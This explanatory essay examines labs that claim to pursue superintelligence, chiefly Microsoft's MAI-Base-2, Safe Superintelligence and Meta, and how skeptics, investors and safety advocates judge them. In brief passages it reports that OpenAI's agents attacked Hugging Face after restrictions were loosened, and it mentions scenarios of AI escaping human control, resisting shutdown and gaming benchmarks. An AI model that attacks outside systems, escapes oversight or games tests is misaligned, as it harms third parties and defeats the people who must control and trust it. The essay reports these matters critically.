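A run of this size shows that Microsoft can train a very large general model without OpenAI, but much less about what Microsoft wants the model for. The run used about 14.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $58 million at a hypothetical $4 an hour, slightly less than one year of the pay package that Matt Deitke reportedly accepted from Meta. The full project cost far more because Microsoft also had to pay for staff, data and earlier experiments, but Microsoft could recover the money by paying OpenAI less.

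It remains unclear how good Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 is. ifeng, citing Business Insider, reported that Suleyman told employees in October that the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute. He based this on confidential comparisons that outsiders cannot repeat. In November, after OpenAI published its perplexity scores, he reported that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, where lower is better and OpenAI had already reached about 0.76. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he then placed the model only "in the same ballpark" as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model.

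### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). On its website, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with one goal and one product.

The argument for a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with no products along the way, is that products distort research. A company with customers has to use chips to serve them and assign staff to sales and new features. It also has to keep up with competitors' releases, which makes it harder to wait when a system might be unsafe. SSI hoped to avoid this by relying on investors' money until it had built superintelligence. That plan requires very patient investors, and it prevents the company from learning from how people use its system.

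FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists a first funding round for Safe Superintelligence (SSI) of $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and another of $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion. Between the two rounds, Nolan's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (2025) reported that Sutskever was seeking more than $1 billion.

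The investors who valued SSI at $32 billion, when it had no revenue, need not have expected it to succeed. If success would make the company worth $3.2 trillion, an investor who saw a 1% chance of that would consider $32 billion a fair price, leaving aside the long wait and the sale of further shares. The valuation shows that investors took the possibility seriously, and perhaps that they trusted Sutskever's reputation.

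In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. Sutskever declined, but Gross, SSI's chief executive, left on June 29 and joined Meta's superintelligence lab. Sutskever replaced him and wrote to employees and investors that they had the compute and the team and "know what to do" (Safe Superintelligence, *Updates*, 2025). Gross had inside knowledge of SSI's research, so his departure may be a bad sign, but it is a weak one because Meta was offering extraordinary pay at the time.

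### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever gave his fullest public account of SSI's thinking in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expected another age of research to follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

Sutskever told Patel that the most basic problem with current models is that they generalize "dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each maneuver. Evolution might explain some of this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution had no time to prepare us for those. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, and that machines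 could have one too. When Patel asked what this method was, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely.

Patel doubted that SSI could test such ideas properly. He said that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies split their computing power among many projects and use much of it to serve customers. He added that important ideas have often needed little computing power at first. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind modern LLMs, used more than 64. His argument is good on finding an idea but less convincing on proving that it works at the frontier, and he accepted Patel's point that researchers came to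 trust the transformer as it succeeded at larger and larger scales.

He was also much less committed to the straight shot, answering "Maybe" when asked whether it was still the plan. His reasons to abandon it were that superintelligence might take a long time and that people learn more about powerful AI by seeing it than by reading about it. Even with a straight shot, he would now release the system gradually. Patel compared this to aviation and the Linux operating system, which became safer because people used them, found failures and fixed them.

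Sutskever also thought of superintelligence as a mind that *can learn* every job, while most definitions require one that can already do them. He described the finished product as something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. If SSI released such a system, its most important abilities would develop after release. Tests before release would then reveal less about what it might eventually do, so SSI would have to keep checking it as it learned.

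### The Nvidia deal and the missing model

On July 27, 2026, SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. NVIDIA (2026) described its investment as "substantial" without giving an amount, and SSI expected the deal to increase its computing power about tenfold. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, adds that the increase should happen within 12 months. Verdict attributes the widely quoted figure of $5 billion for the investment to Bloomberg, and neither company has confirmed it. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts SSI's total funding above $7 billion.

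Nvidia said it had invested after getting rare access to SSI's research, and Sutskever said the research was "worthy of scaling up". An investment by a company with Nvidia's expertise is better evidence than one by a fund that saw only a presentation. However, SSI will run on Nvidia's hardware, so Nvidia could profit from the deal even if the research disappoints.

Rumors of a first model followed. Jiqizhixin (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, traced them to the investor Gavin Baker, who said on a podcast that SSI planned a release in August. Martin Casado, a partner at SSI investor Andreessen Horowitz, then wrote that he had access to the most important new model of the year, but did not name it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* also raised the possibility of a release. As of November 14, 29 months after its founding, SSI had published no model, product,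 paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026), which estimated a 5% chance that it would publish any by the end of the year.

If Sutskever has found a much better way for machines to learn, publishing it could start the race that SSI was founded to avoid. But not publishing would also protect a lab whose ideas had failed. SSI has already let Nvidia examine its research, and it could give independent safety evaluators similar access without publishing everything.

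### Microsoft and SSI under the four tests

SSI has made the clearer costly commitment by giving up more than two years of possible revenue and declining a takeover, although its investors have borne much of the cost. Microsoft has spent heavily, but on models it can sell. Its promise to limit autonomy could become a sacrifice if it led Microsoft to withhold a profitable agent. So far, Microsoft has instead promoted autonomy, advertising models in its November announcement as cheap enough to run agents "24-7 doing real engineering work".

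SSI also has a stronger claim than Microsoft to a distinct research agenda, because it is looking for a new way for models to learn while most of the industry improves the existing one. But Sutskever has described the problem in much more detail than his solution. Microsoft uses broadly the same methods as its rivals. Suleyman's specialized systems would be a real alternative to general superintelligence, but MAI-Base-2 is a general model.

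Microsoft has produced far more checkable work than SSI. Customers can use its models, and its technical report was detailed enough for Willison to find a problem with the company's advertising. SSI has produced nothing for outsiders to examine and, like Meta, has set no public deadline.

**Safety in proportion to the stakes** is hard to establish for either lab. Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety rather than the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. SSI promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but it has not explained how it would measure either, or what it would do if safety fell behind. Suleyman has been unusually frank that containment is unsolved, and Microsoft was the first lab to answer OpenAI's call for shared perplexity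 reporting. Yet the safety measures in the June keynote were watermarks, fewer unnecessary refusals and protections against voice cloning, which are sensible for a product but would do nothing to contain a superintelligence.

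## How skeptics, investors and safety advocates read the labs

Critics who call the labs' claims about superintelligence hype sometimes mean that the companies are insincere and sometimes only that they are wrong. These are separate criticisms, because a company could sincerely try to build superintelligence and fail, or adopt the word to attract money and still build it.

### Marcus's case against LLMs

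Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has argued for years that LLMs will not become superintelligent however large they get. Developers had noticed that models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, and many concluded that enough of both would produce AGI and then superintelligence. Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into this idea. In September 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, he argued in the New York Times, in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (2025), that the so-called scaling laws only describe past trends. He expected larger models to go on making things up and reasoning badly. Altman had hinted that GPT-5 might amount to AGI, but it plainly did not.

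Marcus also distrusts the tests that seem to show rapid progress. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who think AGI has arrived mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for the flexibility that real situations demand.

Marcus's other main argument is financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he wrote that the companies use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead for long, and competition pushes prices down while training costs rise. He cited a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models.

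If Marcus is right, the labs are poor investments and cannot deliver the superintelligence they promise in their names. But that would be weak evidence that they chose the names to raise money or hire people, because a company that sincerely overestimated LLMs would make the same promises as one that knew their limits.

Daly makes the marketing charge more directly in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a commentary on Zuckerberg's August 2026 letter. Daly counted more than fifty uses of "superintelligence" and found no definition, no measure and no account of what would prove that Meta had built it. Meta can therefore present any new feature as progress and defer whatever its models can't do to a future version. Zuckerberg's phrase "beyond human capacity" is a loose definition, too vague to test, so most of the criticism stands. It applies less to OpenAI, which has set dated targets.

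Marcus's predictions about capabilities look weaker than they did in 2025. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent but thinks the forecasting record favors those who expect it. In 2022, for example, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams also points to the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which has doubled every three to four months since 2024. He concludes that the best skeptical arguments cast doubt on how fast and how far AI will go, but not on the direction.

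### Newport's sincere believers

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, agrees with Marcus about LLMs but thinks the labs mean what they say. He wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger LLMs would not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that AI will work out the missing steps by improving itself, calling it a decades-old trope that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

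Newport sees the labs' recklessness as evidence that they are sincere about superintelligence. He argues that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had removed restrictions from them and contained them poorly, in a rush to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. He grants that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may also have played a part. But the more he talked to sources connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, the more he believed that futurist ideas drive much of the companies' irresponsible behavior.

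Newport's dismissal of self-improvement is the weakest part of his essay. According to Williams, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. People still direct the research, and the loop may slow down, but its effect can now be measured. Newport's account of the labs' motives is more persuasive, though he was writing about OpenAI and Anthropic. It fits Meta and Microsoft less well, since most of their published work has an obvious commercial purpose.

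### Wang's warning and the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving".

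The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) shows that Wang was using "superintelligence" in roughly Bostrom's sense rather than Meta's looser one. He argued that if AI could help solve a problem this hard, intelligence was no longer the obstacle. What remained was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Lichtenberg, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, 2026). Wang expected AI to become able to automate all AI research, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control if it then improved itself without constraint.

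The proof itself is correct. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Volunteers tested it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written for Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

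Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but rejected the conclusion that people like Wang drew from it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no close equivalent in fields such as medicine and business. Marcus likened the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess.

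He also objected that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and had yet to teach mathematicians anything general. Anthropic soon answered most of the objection about length by using Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The objection about understanding has lasted longer, and Rubinstein is still working on an account that people can read.

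Deep Blue is a poor comparison because it could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use for programming and office work. But Marcus is right that mathematics is a special case. A model can quickly test an idea in Lean, while a new drug may need years of trials. The "plumbing" and experimentation Wang refers to could therefore take much longer than the word "arriving" suggests.

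The result is also hard to count as evidence for superintelligence labs, since Anthropic does not use that label for any of its units. It shows what LLMs can do when skilled people use them, and it suggests that the label does not reliably indicate which company is furthest ahead. OpenAI, which does use the label, had wanted a similar success. According to Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, it spent $22.5 million in September racing Alpöge and a colleague to a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The mathematics was real research, but prestige more easily explains the hurry to publish first.

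Wang's post was a strange choice as marketing, because it praised a competitor's model and alarmed the public. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, and Megyn Kelly, a conservative broadcaster, responded by demanding action. Wang had also criticized industry colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him rejecting a "handover" of society to AI. After the backlash, he defended Meta's conduct, noting that it had delayed a Muse model by months, but he did not announce any new limit on Meta's work.

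### Meta's spending and its shareholders

We can also test the marketing theory at Meta by looking at its share price. If Zuckerberg talks about superintelligence to please shareholders, the shares should rise, or at least hold up, when he uses it to justify more spending. If they kept falling, we would expect him to spend less or find a better argument.

Meta's capital expenditure has grown very quickly. It was $72.2 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. It has raised the bottom of that range in every quarterly report since. The latest forecast, from October, is $135 billion to $145 billion, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the money left after such investments, fell from $10.6 billion to minus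 $2.1 billion.

Shareholders reacted badly to Meta's first big spending increase. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would have to invest even more aggressively in 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported. He said the company was preparing for superintelligence, which he called a "generational paradigm shift" (Business Today, 2025). The shares fell 11% the next day, their steepest decline in three years. However, Meta had also announced a $16 billion tax charge, which Newser's *Meta Stock Plunges After Tax Hit Hammers Earnings* (2025) treats as the main cause of the drop.

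Meta's shares fell again in April 2026, after it raised its spending forecast to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It was their worst day in six months, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026). The Miami Herald's *JPMorgan downgrades Meta stock* puts the fall at more than 10%, or roughly $175 billion of market value. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan, whom Circlo describes as one of Meta's most vocal advocates on Wall Street, withdrew his buy recommendation, mainly because of the spending. His bank expected Meta's free cash flow to reach minus $24 billion in 2027. As before, there was other bad news that day, as Meta had fewer daily users than analysts expected.

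Investors seem to have been happier with the lab's products than with its budget. Stocktwits' *META Stock Rout Deepens Overnight On Capex Woes* noted that Meta's shares were heading for their best month in a year before the April results, three weeks after the release of Muse Spark. This is only weak evidence, because a month's trading reflects much more than one model.

Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% in October 2026 after it reported strong revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). By the next morning they were down 3%. Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, attributed the fall to Meta's AI spending. Meta had also taken a $10 billion legal charge, and a judge in New Mexico had just ordered it to pay $25 billion more. Before the results, Melissa Otto, an analyst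 at S&P Global, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns.

If the label was meant to lift Meta's share price, it has not worked well, yet Zuckerberg has kept both the label and the spending. That counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory. He may still use superintelligence to justify spending that shareholders dislike, and they might have sold even more shares without that justification. He also has less need to please them because he controls the company. The justification may matter more from now on, since Meta plans to raise money by selling a new class of shares without voting rights.

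Safe Superintelligence's valuation shows that a promise of superintelligence can raise money from private investors who choose to bet on it. Many of Meta's shareholders, by contrast, bought into an advertising company.

### The November market fall

Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026 after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. On November 16, Marcus (2026) declared in *Game over, man* that the AI bubble had popped. He argued that Nvidia had been financing much of the industry by investing in its own customers, and that a new chief executive was unlikely to keep doing so. By the following weekend, the technology-heavy Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. President Trump then intervened, Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and the market recovered enough for Lichtenberg to write that the bubble "refuses to pop".

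One executive's resignation started the fall, so the fall is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is near, but it does support Marcus's point about how much the industry depends on Nvidia. Safe Superintelligence is especially exposed, because its planned tenfold increase in computing power comes from its partnership with Nvidia. Marcus also noted that the Riemann proof hardly moved Anthropic's share price after hours, and quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. Investors can believe that AI is becoming extraordinarily capable and still doubt that the companies building it will profit.

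### Why safety advocates take the aim seriously

Safety advocates start from the companies' stated goals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement notes that many leading AI companies have declared superintelligence their goal. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

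The institute also grades companies on safety. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index gave OpenAI a C+ and Meta a D, and did not grade Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. A panel of experts assigns the grades, but the institute, which wants superintelligence banned, chose what to measure. A company can also score badly because it discloses little, even if it does more on safety than it reports.

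Warnings from inside the industry grew much louder in autumn 2026. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying there was a high chance that AI would become superintelligent, escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research there, supported him and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. In October Bengio published an essay urging staff who care about safety to leave the frontier labs.

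Safety advocates can be alarmed without believing every company statement. Suppose someone gives the labs only a 5% chance of building superintelligence within ten years, and thinks there is a 20% chance of global catastrophe if they do. The combined risk is 1%, far more than most people would accept from any other industry. Williams makes a similar point against his fellow skeptics. He argues that none of their arguments is decisive, so they have to allow that the believers might be right, and policy should reflect that.

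### Do warnings of doom sell AI?

Some critics reply that the warnings are advertising. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) calls them "criti-hype", historian of technology Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth an enormous investment. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that the danger becomes a reason to build the technology, since worse people will develop it if conscientious people do not. On that reasoning, a frightening warning can help a lab raise money even when everyone involved believes it.

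A good way to judge such a warning is to ask what the people giving it stand to lose. Coxon gave up his job. Bengio's advice, if people followed it, would deprive the labs of the staff they pay so much to recruit, and the ban that he and Hinton want would close down the whole enterprise, so these warnings would make poor marketing. Warnings from executives deserve more suspicion. Wang called for the industry to act "meaningfully" differently, which commits Meta to nothing in particular. Hubinger is harder to judge because he still works for a company that benefits from seeming both powerful and responsible.

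Seymour also argues that the feared scenario rests on a confusion. He writes that an LLM, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own, so it cannot form a secret plan to resist being switched off. He may be right about what goes on inside the models, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they had goals in any deep sense.

### Where skeptics and advocates part

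Many skeptics and advocates agree that the labs' assurances deserve little trust. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but found his account of dangerous thinking inside two leading labs disconcerting and plausible. Newport wants outside intervention because he doubts that the labs can reform themselves. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse not to act. Even Wang made much the same complaint about inevitability.

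They disagree about how capable the systems will become, and therefore how much time governments have to regulate them. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and thinks ordinary safety precautions and a focus on useful products would prevent most of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that AI capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year. If Newport is right, governments can learn from accidents like the Hugging Face attack and tighten the rules as they go, but if the faster forecast is right, they may not learn enough in time.
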